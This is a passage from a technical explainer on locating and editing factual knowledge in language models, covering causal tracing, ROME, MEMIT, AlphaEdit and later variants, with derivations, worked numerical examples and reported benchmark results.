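Causal tracing runs the model three times on one prompt. The first run is normal, and the experimenter saves every internal vector. In the second, random noise added to the subject's tokens at the input hides what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. The third run has the same noise, but the experimenter puts one saved vector back at one token and one layer. The indirect effect of that vector is the probability it recovers:

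indirect effect = P(Seattle, noise, one vector restored) − P(Seattle, noise)

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. Noise cut the mean probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the running vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. Restoring the output of a single feed-forward block usually had little effect, so they restored ten neighbouring blocks at a time, which recovered up to 6.6 points at the last subject token, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that the middle feed-forward blocks retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

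Some facts don't fit the pattern. When the model recalls who makes Windows Media Player, for example, the decisive token is "Windows".

ROME edits layer 18 of GPT-2 XL for every fact, without tracing each fact first. The average effect of the feed-forward blocks peaked nearby, around layer 17. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store any fact equally well.

### The key and the value

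ROME computes the key k\* by averaging the keys at the last token of "Space Needle" after short random prefixes that the model generates. The ROME paper gives the number of prefixes as 50 in its main text and 20 in its appendix. The exact number hardly matters, since longer or more numerous prefixes changed the overall CounterFact score by at most 0.1. Using no prefix lowered it from 89.2 to 86.1.

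ROME finds the value v\* by gradient descent, treating the edited block's output at the last subject token as a free vector. The loss has two parts. The first is the average of −log P(Paris) over the prefixed prompts. The second penalizes changes in what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

The penalty is meant to prevent what Meng and colleagues call essence drift. After a fine-tuning edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL adopted the new location but wrote about the island as if it were a university, with a campus and a medical school. The search for v\* takes at most 20 steps.

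### Deriving the update

The plain pseudoinverse edit is the smallest change Δ that sends k\* to v\*. ROME looks for the change that disturbs ordinary text least. If k is the key of a random token of text, the edit shifts that token's output by Δk, so the quantity to minimise is

average of ‖Δk‖² over text, subject to Δk\* = r

where r = v\* − Wk\* is the residual. As before, it is enough to solve for one row a of Δ. The average of (a·k)² is aᵀCa, where C is the key covariance, the average of k kᵀ. The row must also satisfy a·k\* = rᵢ. At the minimum, the gradient of aᵀCa has to be parallel to the gradient of the constraint, so Ca is a multiple of k\*, and a is a multiple of C⁻¹k\*. The constraint fixes the multiple. Stacking the rows gives

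Δ = r (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

This is still a rank-one update. If C is a multiple of the identity, it reduces to the plain pseudoinverse edit, r k\*ᵀ/‖k\*‖². In general, ROME is the pseudoinverse edit carried out in coordinates where the keys from text have the same mean square in every direction.

Meng and colleagues instead assume that training left W as the best least-squares memory for some set of keys and values, and look for the best memory that also stores the new pair exactly. Under that assumption, the error of the edited matrix is the old error plus the total disturbance ‖ΔK‖², so minimising the error and minimising the disturbance give the same solution. Minimising disturbance is the safer justification because it doesn't require W to have been optimal.

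Take k\* = (3, 4) and r = (5, 0) again, and suppose that text uses the first coordinate heavily (average square 9) and the second lightly (average square 1), with no correlation between them.

| | Pseudoinverse edit | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage to (1, 0), the heavily used direction | 12% | 2% |
| Leakage to (0, 1), the lightly used direction | 16% | 24% |
| Leakage to (4, 3) | 96% | 78% |
| Leakage to (4, −3) | 0% | −63% |
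| Size of Δ | 1 | 1.18 |
| Average squared shift on text | 3.88 | 1.47 |

ROME's change is larger, but it disturbs text less than half as much. The covariance weighting moves leakage into directions that text seldom uses, so some inputs, such as (4, −3), can be disturbed more. The formula also gives neighbouring subjects no special protection. Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 tokens sampled from all of Wikipedia, so the keys of other towers in Seattle barely affect the average. Experiments are needed to measure how much the weighting helps a real model.

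ROME is therefore single-sample in its target and closed-form in its last step only:

| Ingredient | Data | Method | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 1,000 known facts | Causal tracing | Once per model |
| Covariance C | 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia | Average | Once per layer |
| Key k\* | The subject's name after random prefixes | Average | Every edit |
| Value v\* | The new fact after random prefixes, and one "is a" prompt | Gradient descent on one vector | Every edit |
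| Update Δ | The four ingredients above and W | Formula | Every edit |

An edit to GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on one graphics card.

### The original results

In 2022, Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL and 2,000 with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Efficacy, generalisation and specificity again depend on whether the old or the new answer is more probable. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low.

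| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
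| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-J | MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Constrained fine-tuning limits how far each weight can move, and MEND trains a separate network to turn gradients into edits. Both fine-tuning methods lost either generalisation or specificity, while ROME kept most of both.

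The scores overstate how well every editor works, since the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edit's own prompt, but by 62.7 on rephrasings. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited by ROME and by constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact, but found them somewhat less fluent. Occasionally an edit wrecks the whole model, which averages like these can fail to show.

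### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME's constraint allows for one new fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which drops the constraint and adds up two squared errors, one for the new facts and one for the old memories. With the new keys as the columns of K and their residuals as the columns of R, the minimum is

Δ = R Kᵀ (λC + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

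The number λ sets how much the old memories count. It is typically 15,000, which gives them the weight of 15,000 average tokens of text. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, with the new facts as an equality constraint in ROME and a least-squares term in MEMIT.

For a single fact, the MEMIT formula simplifies to

Δ = r (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (λ + k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

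This is ROME's update multiplied by s/(λ + s), where s = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*. As λ approaches zero, the update approaches ROME's, and if C is the identity, the update is the ridge edit from the first section. Over ordinary text, s averages exactly the number of entries in a key, which is 16,384 for GPT-J, so a key with average s would get only about 52% of the shift the formula aims for. Keys that are unusual for ordinary text have a larger s and get more of that shift.

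MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), on the grounds that a range of blocks takes part in recall and that smaller weight changes are more robust. Gradient descent first finds the running vector at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. MEMIT then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the gap between the current vector and this target, reruns the model, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of the remaining gap, and so on until layer 8, which must supply the rest. Each layer can therefore make up for some of the shortfall from earlier layers. If the shifts simply added up and every layer delivered 52% of its share, the six layers would close about 79% of the gap.

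Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J. MEMIT reached 96.7% efficacy and 89.7% generalisation, while specificity fell slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, reached 21.0% efficacy, 19.6% generalisation and 0.9% specificity. The matrix formula takes up little of the running time for such a batch, because every fact still needs its own gradient search. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) allows up to 25 gradient steps per fact and reports about nine hours for 10,000 edits to GPT-J, or about three seconds each.

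### Does tracing find the right layer?

To check causal tracing, Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best at layer 18, close to the tracing peak. The researchers took this as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. But the tracing and editing peaks were both averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing one fact at a time.

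*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Many of the traces peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, some at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20. The paper then edited every fact with ROME at nine different layers. The strength of a fact's trace at a layer was a poor guide to how well editing there worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how far the new answer's probability rose, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

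ROME averaged above 96% of the maximum possible rise at every layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects little more than the failure at the last layer. It also left almost nothing for tracing to explain. Success on rephrased prompts is a better test because it varied more from fact to fact. On that measure, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation, and tracing added only 2.4 points.

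Hase and colleagues then looked for the connection in other editing tasks. They erased facts, strengthened them, and made the model give the right answer despite the noise that causal tracing uses. Across five tasks and four editing methods, tracing never added more than 3.2 points. It added essentially nothing for erasing a fact with ROME, where knowing the fact's location should matter most. Restricting the analysis to the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers didn't help either.

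Hase and colleagues explain this by suggesting that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to. Since every block adds to the same running vector, an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture. The finding matters little for ROME as an editing method, since it uses one layer for all facts anyway, but it undermines the argument that a successful edit confirms where the fact was. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that one part of the tracing result still holds: the last subject token is a good place to edit.

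Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an edit can work in a block that had no part in recalling the fact. Their toy network turns an input x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which equals x. The first entry has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero. Replacing the component along (1, 1, 0) with its value from a run on another input, x′, changes the hidden vector to ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output to x′. This makes it look as though the network stores its input along (1, 1, 0), although the original output depended entirely on the third entry.

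Feed-forward blocks have many spare dimensions for this, because a key has more entries than the block's output. In GPT-2 Small, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of key space have no effect on the down-projection's output. Makelov and colleagues examined a block that earlier work had found unimportant for choosing between two names in a sentence. Swapping its whole hidden vector moved the model's preference 8% away from the intended name, but swapping only the component along one well-chosen direction moved it 46.7% toward that name. They also show that such a swap is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit. In ROME, the key for "Space Needle" identifies the subject even in a block that contributes nothing about Seattle, and the edit can attach any output to that key.

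Experiments outside fact editing support the same conclusion. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make the language model Alpaca-7B more truthful by changing the output of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a standard edit, heads that appeared to encode truthfulness did far better than random ones, but this apparent advantage came from a poor choice of edit. When they optimised the edit for each set of heads, random heads often did just as well, and 5 of 24 randomly chosen heads were each enough on their own.

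The choice of layer still matters. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used a variant of ROME to edit each fact at every layer of three models, then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. On CounterFact, the best single layer gave 98.7% efficacy on GPT-2 XL, 99.95% on LLaMA2-7B and 100% on Gemma3-12B, while the best layer for each fact gave 100% on all three. The gap was wider on WikiBio, which has longer texts. For GPT-2 XL, the best single layer gave 82.6% and the best layer for each fact gave 89.0%, while the layer that causal tracing picked gave 68.9%.

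Datta and colleagues also propose a way to find a good layer that needs less computation. For a sample of facts, they compute the gradients of the loss on the old answer and on the new one with respect to each layer's weights, and choose the layer where the two gradients have the largest total dot product. On GPT-2 XL, this improved the overall score by an average of 1.94% over causal tracing, which beat choosing a random layer. In some models, a good layer mainly improves generalisation to rephrasings. On LLaMA2-7B, efficacy averaged 95.8% with random layers and 96.3% with their chosen layer, while generalisation rose from 81.2% to 89.9%. Causal tracing was sometimes as slow as trying every layer.

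The average trace seems to identify good layers to edit better in some models than in others. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared tracing and editing layer by layer in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Trace strength and editing success were almost perfectly correlated across layers in LLaDA (0.98) but only weakly in Dream (0.33), where edits still worked in layers with weak traces. Other ways of locating facts agreed with causal tracing in both models, so the tracing method is unlikely to have caused the mismatch in Dream.

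For individual facts, the traces are unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the location of the Eiffel Tower traced to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt. These are only a few examples, but a trace that changes with the wording cannot determine where to make an edit that should hold for every wording. The layer also depends on the form of the knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule peaked in earlier layers than worked instances, which led to a method that edits separate groups of layers.

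Location can matter a great deal in a different architecture. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studies a model with an addressable memory, where each fact is read mainly from one of many separate stores. That store carried 93% to 98% of the weight, and intervening on a different store left recall intact. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through every block, so no block is bypassed in this way.

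Recent work has only partly moved away from using causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) still uses it to choose six consecutive layers for each model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used it to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, but also ran MEMIT on eight candidate ranges with the same 1,000 facts. *CounterMoral* (2026) skips tracing and runs ROME at the default layer of an editing library. A fixed layer is convenient for single-sample editing because someone can choose it once, by testing edits on a sample of other facts, and then make each new edit without searching for where that fact is stored.

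## One update under different choices of what to preserve

The pseudoinverse edit and ROME write the same kind of residual r for a key k, but they multiply it by different row vectors, and the row determines which other inputs share the shift. AlphaEdit, an editor from 2024, uses yet another row. For a single fact, and leaving ridge terms aside, all three follow one formula:

Δ = r (Mk)ᵀ / (k·Mk)

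M is a symmetric matrix that weights the directions of key space. As long as k·Mk is positive, Δk equals r, so M makes no difference to the edited key itself. For any other input x, the leakage is

(k·Mx) / (k·Mk)

If M is the identity, this is the pseudoinverse edit. If M is the inverse of the key covariance C, it is ROME. If M is a projector P, which deletes some directions and leaves the others unchanged, it is a null-space edit, the smallest change that sends k to its new value and has no effect along the deleted directions.

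The three choices are easiest to compare along one eigenvector of C at a time. Each eigenvector is a direction in key space, and its eigenvalue α is the average squared component of ordinary keys along that direction.

| Choice of M | Weight on a direction of strength α |
|---|---|
| Identity | 1 |
| Inverse covariance | 1/α |
| Inverse covariance with a ridge term | 1/(α + λ) |
| Null-space projector with threshold τ | 0 if α is above τ, otherwise 1 |

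The identity gives every direction the same weight, however much ordinary text uses it. The inverse covariance reduces a direction's weight gradually as use increases, while the projector cuts it to zero above a threshold. Adding a ridge term λ moves the inverse covariance towards a multiple of the identity, because α hardly affects the weight once λ is much larger than α.

### A worked example

Suppose ordinary text produces four keys equally often: (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). The average of k kᵀ is a diagonal matrix with entries 100, 0.5 and 0.5, so its inverse has entries 0.01, 2 and 2. The projector deletes the large first coordinate, which all four keys share, and keeps the other two. The edited key is (10, 1, 0), and (10, 0.7, 0.3) stands for the same subject in a reworded prompt.

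| | Identity | Inverse covariance | Projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage to (10, 0, 1) | 99% | 33% | 0% |
| Leakage to (10, −1, 0) | 98% | −33% | −100% |
| Leakage to (10, 0.7, 0.3), the rewording | 99.7% | 80% | 70% |
| Size of Δ, if r has length 1 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Average squared shift over the four keys | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

For (10, 0, 1), the covariance calculation divides k·C⁻¹x = 10 × 0.01 × 10 = 1 by k·C⁻¹k = 1 + 2 = 3, giving 1/3. The pseudoinverse edit is by far the smallest of the three, but it shifts all four ordinary keys almost equally. The projector leaves (10, 0, 1) unchanged but gives (10, −1, 0) the full shift in reverse, because that key and the edited key are exact opposites once the first coordinate is removed. The inverse covariance gives the lowest average disturbance because ROME's derivation minimises that quantity.

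No edit can change the output for the first key while preserving the outputs for the other three, because (10, 1, 0) = (10, 0, 1) + (10, 0, −1) − (10, −1, 0). A null-space edit is possible here only because the projector treats a strength of 0.5 as negligible.

The shared coordinate explains why the pseudoinverse edit spreads. Write the edited key as c + u and another key as c + w, where c is the part they share and u and w are at right angles to c and to each other. The leakage is then

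‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖u‖²)

This is close to 100% whenever the shared part is much longer than the distinctive part, even if u and w have nothing in common. In a real layer, hidden units that are active on nearly every token would create such a shared part.

The inverse covariance limits the effect of c, no matter how long c is. If the first coordinate were 1,000 instead of 10, its strength would be 1,000,000, and it would still contribute 1 to k·C⁻¹x. The total k·C⁻¹k grows with the number of dimensions, so in a version of the example with 3,072 coordinates instead of three, the leakage between two keys with different distinctive coordinates would fall from 33% to 1/3,072, or about 0.03%. The pseudoinverse edit would still leak 99%. Real keys overlap in more complicated ways, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

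C has to be the average of k kᵀ, without subtracting the average key. A standard covariance subtracts it, which in this example would set the strength of the shared direction to zero. With a small ridge term added to make the covariance matrix invertible, its inverse would then put the most weight on the direction we need to protect.

### Removing the covariance from a rank-one edit

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran ROME's update with and without the covariance. Oskin trained the test model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and keys of 3,072 entries. The edits changed layer 10 to make a chosen token a likely prediction. With the identity in place of C⁻¹, the target rose to fifth place, but the edit also promoted it about seventy times as far everywhere else. The formula predicts this if most keys share a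 large component, because every token then receives much of the shift designed to promote the target.

With the covariance and a value found by gradient descent, the target reached first place, and elsewhere its rank number fell only to about 80% of its original value, for example from 1,000 to 800. But the edit also raised the loss on held-out text by 0.611 nats (natural-log units), which multiplies perplexity by about 1.8. Oskin then replaced the gradient-searched value with a simple closed-form one, the direction that most directly raises the target's score. That edit brought the target into the top ten and raised the loss by 0.068 nats, or perplexity by about 7%. The two edits did not promote the target equally far, so their loss increases are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a good M does not make up for a damaging value.

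The ablation covers only one late layer of one small model, where little computation remains between the edit and the prediction. In a middle layer of a larger model, later blocks might dampen or amplify a widespread shift. The change in the target's rank also doesn't measure how many predictions changed, since a token can move from 50,000th place to 700th without changing the model's answer.

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) argues against using the covariance, treating the identity as the neutral choice and holding that both C⁻¹ and projectors derived from C distort edits. Its concern is that such edits generalise poorly, and the worked example shows how this can happen. The rewording received 99.7% of the shift from the pseudoinverse edit, 80% with the inverse covariance and 70% with the projector. Using C⁻¹ or a projector to reduce unwanted leakage also reduces wanted leakage if a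 rewording changes the distinctive part of the key. The paper also argues that a new key naturally lies in the null space of C, which would make a projector redundant. That cannot be true of keys that share a large component with ordinary text, and Oskin's result is hard to explain without such a component.

### AlphaEdit's projector

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, use a projector in place of MEMIT's penalty for disturbing old memories. They collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia samples in a matrix K₀ and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. They discard every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is above 0.01, use the rest as the columns of a matrix Û, and define the projector as P = ÛÛᵀ. P depends only on the model and the sampled text, so they can compute it once and reuse it for all later edits.

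If P removed every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, PK₀ would be zero, and no edit of the form ΔP could change the output for any key in K₀. Fang and colleagues prove this and present it as a guarantee for preserved knowledge. They use a threshold because, as they acknowledge, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice. With the threshold, the guarantee holds only approximately, and how closely it holds depends on the size of the edit.

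The full update is

Δ = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, R their residuals, and Kₚ the keys of earlier edits, whose outputs should stay as they are. The identity matrix is a ridge term with λ = 1. For the first edit to a model, with one fact and a general ridge term, the formula reduces to

Δ = r (Pk)ᵀ / (λ + k·Pk)

The ridge term matters more here than in the plain edit because Pk can be much shorter than k. In the worked example, k·k is 101 but k·Pk is only 1. With λ = 1, the projected edit produces half of the intended shift, while an unprojected one would produce 99%. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) also describes how projection reduces the effect on the target fact when its key shares a large component with ordinary keys. That paper writes AlphaEdit as a finished MEMIT update multiplied by P, but Fang and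 colleagues' formula solves for the best edit within the allowed directions. Their formula can therefore make up for the lost part of the key with a larger change, up to the limit that the ridge term sets.

A short calculation shows what the threshold does guarantee. Suppose that the eigenvalues come from the average of k kᵀ over text. Every direction the edit can use then has a strength of at most τ, and so

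average of ‖Δk‖² over text ≤ τ ‖Δ‖²

The size of Δ for one fact is ‖r‖ times ‖Pk‖/(λ + ‖Pk‖²), which is at most ‖r‖/(2√λ). With τ = 0.01 and λ = 1, the typical (root-mean-square) shift on text like the sample is therefore at most 5% of the residual. With λ = 0.00001, the limit is about 16 times the residual, which gives no protection. Both the projector and the ridge term are needed, because the projector limits the disturbance relative to the size of the edit and the ridge term limits that size. Because the bound is an average over text, it can also miss large shifts to a few rare keys, such as those of closely related subjects.

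### AlphaEdit's results

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, applying each batch to the weights left by the previous one. As in the ROME experiments, the scores depend on which of two answers is more probable.

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
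| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 |

AlphaEdit beat MEMIT on every score. The gap in efficacy was largest on Llama-3-8B, where MEMIT had largely broken down. AlphaEdit still lowered specificity by 8 to 22 points, so the projector protected neighbouring subjects much less than the word "guarantee" implies. The projector deletes directions based on Wikipedia keys in general, and the keys of a few specific neighbours can differ from the edited key mainly in directions that it keeps. On six language-understanding tasks, Llama-3-8B performed about as well after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits as before.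 With the other methods, its scores were falling quickly towards zero after 2,000 edits.

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran the released code and obtained almost the same efficacy, generalisation and specificity on all three models. On Llama-3-8B, specificity was 69.0, compared with 67.9 in the original. They could not reproduce the scores for fluency and consistency with the new fact. Their consistency score for the edited Llama was 3.4, compared with 32.4 in the original. But the unedited model also scored 3.6 in their runs, so the mismatch probably comes from the measurement rather than from damage to the model. The method worked less evenly on newer models. On Llama-3.2-1B, efficacy reached 91.7, but specificity fell from 85.1 to 60.0.

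### Is it the projector or the ridge term?

In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) analysed AlphaEdit's components and found that its projector removes very little. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions in key space exceeded the default threshold, so the projector P was almost the identity matrix. Removing the projector but keeping the ridge term barely changed efficacy, generalisation or specificity over most of the range of λ.

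Changing λ had a much larger effect. At 0.00001, all three scores collapsed, and the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as edits accumulated. From 0.001 upwards, the updates stayed bounded. Between 0.001 and 1, the average of the three scores varied by less than 1.6 points on each of three models, so the ridge term has to be large enough but doesn't need precise tuning. When Yang and colleagues lowered the threshold so that the projector removed more directions, specificity improved, but efficacy and generalisation dropped sharply. The worked example has the same trade-off because the direction that ordinary keys share is also part of the edited key.

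Their own method, FisherEdit, drops the projector and gives every individual weight its own ridge term, according to how strongly the model's predictions depend on that weight. For one fact and no earlier edits, row i of the update is

rᵢ (Dᵢ⁻¹k)ᵀ / (λ + k·Dᵢ⁻¹k)

where Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix of importance scores for that row. This is the common formula with a ridge term and a different M for each row. The update is therefore no longer rank-one, and the shift for another input need not lie along r.

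A control experiment for FisherEdit doubles as a test of the identity. After about 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, equal importance scores gave nearly the same result as AlphaEdit:

| Editor, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 90.2 | 73.3 | 87.7 |
| Ridge term alone, equal scores | 99.9 | 91.0 | 72.2 | 87.7 |
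| FisherEdit | 99.9 | 90.9 | 75.7 | 88.8 |

The gain in specificity from importance scores is uncertain. When Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison of FisherEdit with AlphaEdit over three random orders of the edits, the two methods had nearly equal specificity (73.9 and 73.8), but FisherEdit generalised better (92.7 against 90.2).

The good result for equal scores seems to contradict Oskin's ablation, in which the identity promoted the target everywhere. Batching probably explains the difference. Suppose that 100 edited keys share a component of length 10 and each has its own perpendicular part of length 1. An edit made alone gives any other key with the same shared component 99% of that edit's residual. The pseudoinverse solution for the whole batch gives that key about 1% of each of the 100 residuals, which adds up to roughly their average. If the residuals point in unrelated directions,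 that average is only about a tenth as long as a single residual.

Batching reduces leakage through the shared component, and in later batches the term for earlier edits adds further protection. Neither helps when the first edit to a model contains only one fact. AlphaEdit's scores after thousands of batched edits are therefore weak evidence that the identity, or a projector close to it, is safe for a single-sample edit. Oskin's test is closer to the single-sample case, but it used a much smaller model.

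### How much text the covariance needs

The covariance only has to be computed once per layer, but this can take a long time. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that MEMIT's developers ran about 44 million tokens through the model for each edited layer. That took 36 hours on one graphics card for all the edited layers of GPT-J. The ROME paper gives the sample as 100,000 tokens, but 100,000 Wikipedia passages of about 440 tokens each would account for the larger figure. Yang and colleagues measured 10.8 hours for AlphaEdit's covariance and projector, compared with 18 minutes for FisherEdit's importance scores, which need only 1,000 exam questions.

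Each sampled key adds a rank-one matrix k kᵀ to the sum, and in MEMIT's formula the edited key adds one more. For keys with n entries, the sum can therefore have an inverse only if the sample contains at least n − 1 linearly independent keys, which is about 6,400 for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J.

Even when C is invertible, C⁻¹ may be inaccurate. With barely enough keys, some directions look almost unused by chance, and their tiny estimated strengths become huge weights in C⁻¹. The edit then goes mainly into directions that ordinary text does use. For independent random keys of equal true strength in every direction, a standard result in random matrix theory puts the weakest estimated strength close to zero with n keys, at about 9% of the true value with 2n keys, and at about 47% with 10n keys. Neighbouring tokens produce related keys, so real text should need more keys for the same accuracy.

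Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with batches of 1 to 1,024 facts, including 1,000 separate single edits. Using only the theoretical minimum number of tokens harmed the edits, and on Llama-2-7B it sometimes gave a matrix with no inverse. Twice the minimum was enough for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to nearly match the results from the full sample. For GPT-J, that was about 32,000 tokens, less than 0.08% of the original number. Llama-2-7B needed about ten times the minimum to match the full sample reliably, and small MEMIT batches also needed a ridge term. They recommend ten times the minimum as a general rule, which cuts the preparation for a new model to minutes.

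These results make covariance weighting practical for someone who wants to make one edit to a new model, but they cover only CounterFact scores. Gupta and colleagues did not test whether a small sample protects performance on other tasks or whether it is enough when edits accumulate.

### Which text to protect

A larger sample makes the estimate of C more precise but cannot add protection for a kind of text that the sample leaves out. *Moir* makes this argument through K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), an approximation of how sensitive a model's predictions are to changes in one layer's weights. K-FAC describes the layer with two matrices. A is the average of k kᵀ for the vectors entering the layer, and G is the average of g gᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For an edit Δ = r aᵀ, the estimated damage is

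(r·Gr) (a·Aa)

The residual r is fixed before the formula runs, so the choice of a affects only the second factor, and the best a is A⁻¹k divided by k·A⁻¹k. This is the common formula with M = A⁻¹. *Moir* extends the argument to every possible Δ and to several facts at once, where the solution is

Δ = R (KᵀA⁻¹K)⁻¹ KᵀA⁻¹

G does not appear in the solution, although the solution is unique only if G is positive definite, a slightly stronger condition than the one in the paper's proof. The covariance C is A estimated from a chosen sample, so the update depends on other text only through that sample, and using Wikipedia as the sample means protecting encyclopedic prose.

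G still matters when choosing r, because the factor r·Gr can make one value far more harmful than another that produces the same answer. No choice of M can correct that. Oskin's two values, which did very different amounts of damage, are consistent with this.

*Moir* tested how much the sample matters by making 2,000 edits to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with MEMIT. With C computed from Wikipedia, the edited model solved 35.2% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K and 14.0% of the programming tasks in HumanEval. With C computed from the model's pretraining mixture, it solved 48.5% of GSM8K and 23.8% of HumanEval, though editing quality fell modestly.

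They then estimated C from text that the model itself generates. Each passage starts from one random token because, without it, passages tended to open like a chatbot's reply, with words such as "Certainly!". Generating the text takes about two hours per model. After 20,000 batch edits to Qwen3-8B with AlphaEdit, accuracy on GSM8K was 79.9% when C came from the self-generated text and 10.9% when it came from Wikipedia. Scores on general-knowledge and common-sense benchmarks stayed near their original level with either sample, so an evaluation using only those benchmarks would have missed the damage.

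This large effect is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' finding that AlphaEdit's projector is nearly the identity. The experiments differ in model, number of edits and tests. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of removing the projector on edited facts and their neighbours, but not on mathematics. A few dozen directions out of thousands might matter much more for arithmetic than for facts about neighbouring subjects. Repeating the Qwen3 experiment without the projector would help settle the question. The Moir experiments also do not establish how much the sample matters for one edit, because they involve hundreds to thousands of edits to instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

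### SUIT: protecting what subjects share

Park and colleagues, whose editor SUIT (Subspace Knowledge Edit) removes from the key the directions that subjects share, make a narrower choice. They remove just enough of these directions, strongest first, to account for a set share of the total squared strength of the subjects' keys, again without subtracting the average key. The share is 40% for Llama-3-8B and 60% for GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B. With these directions as the columns of a matrix S, the new key is

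k′ = k − S Sᵀk

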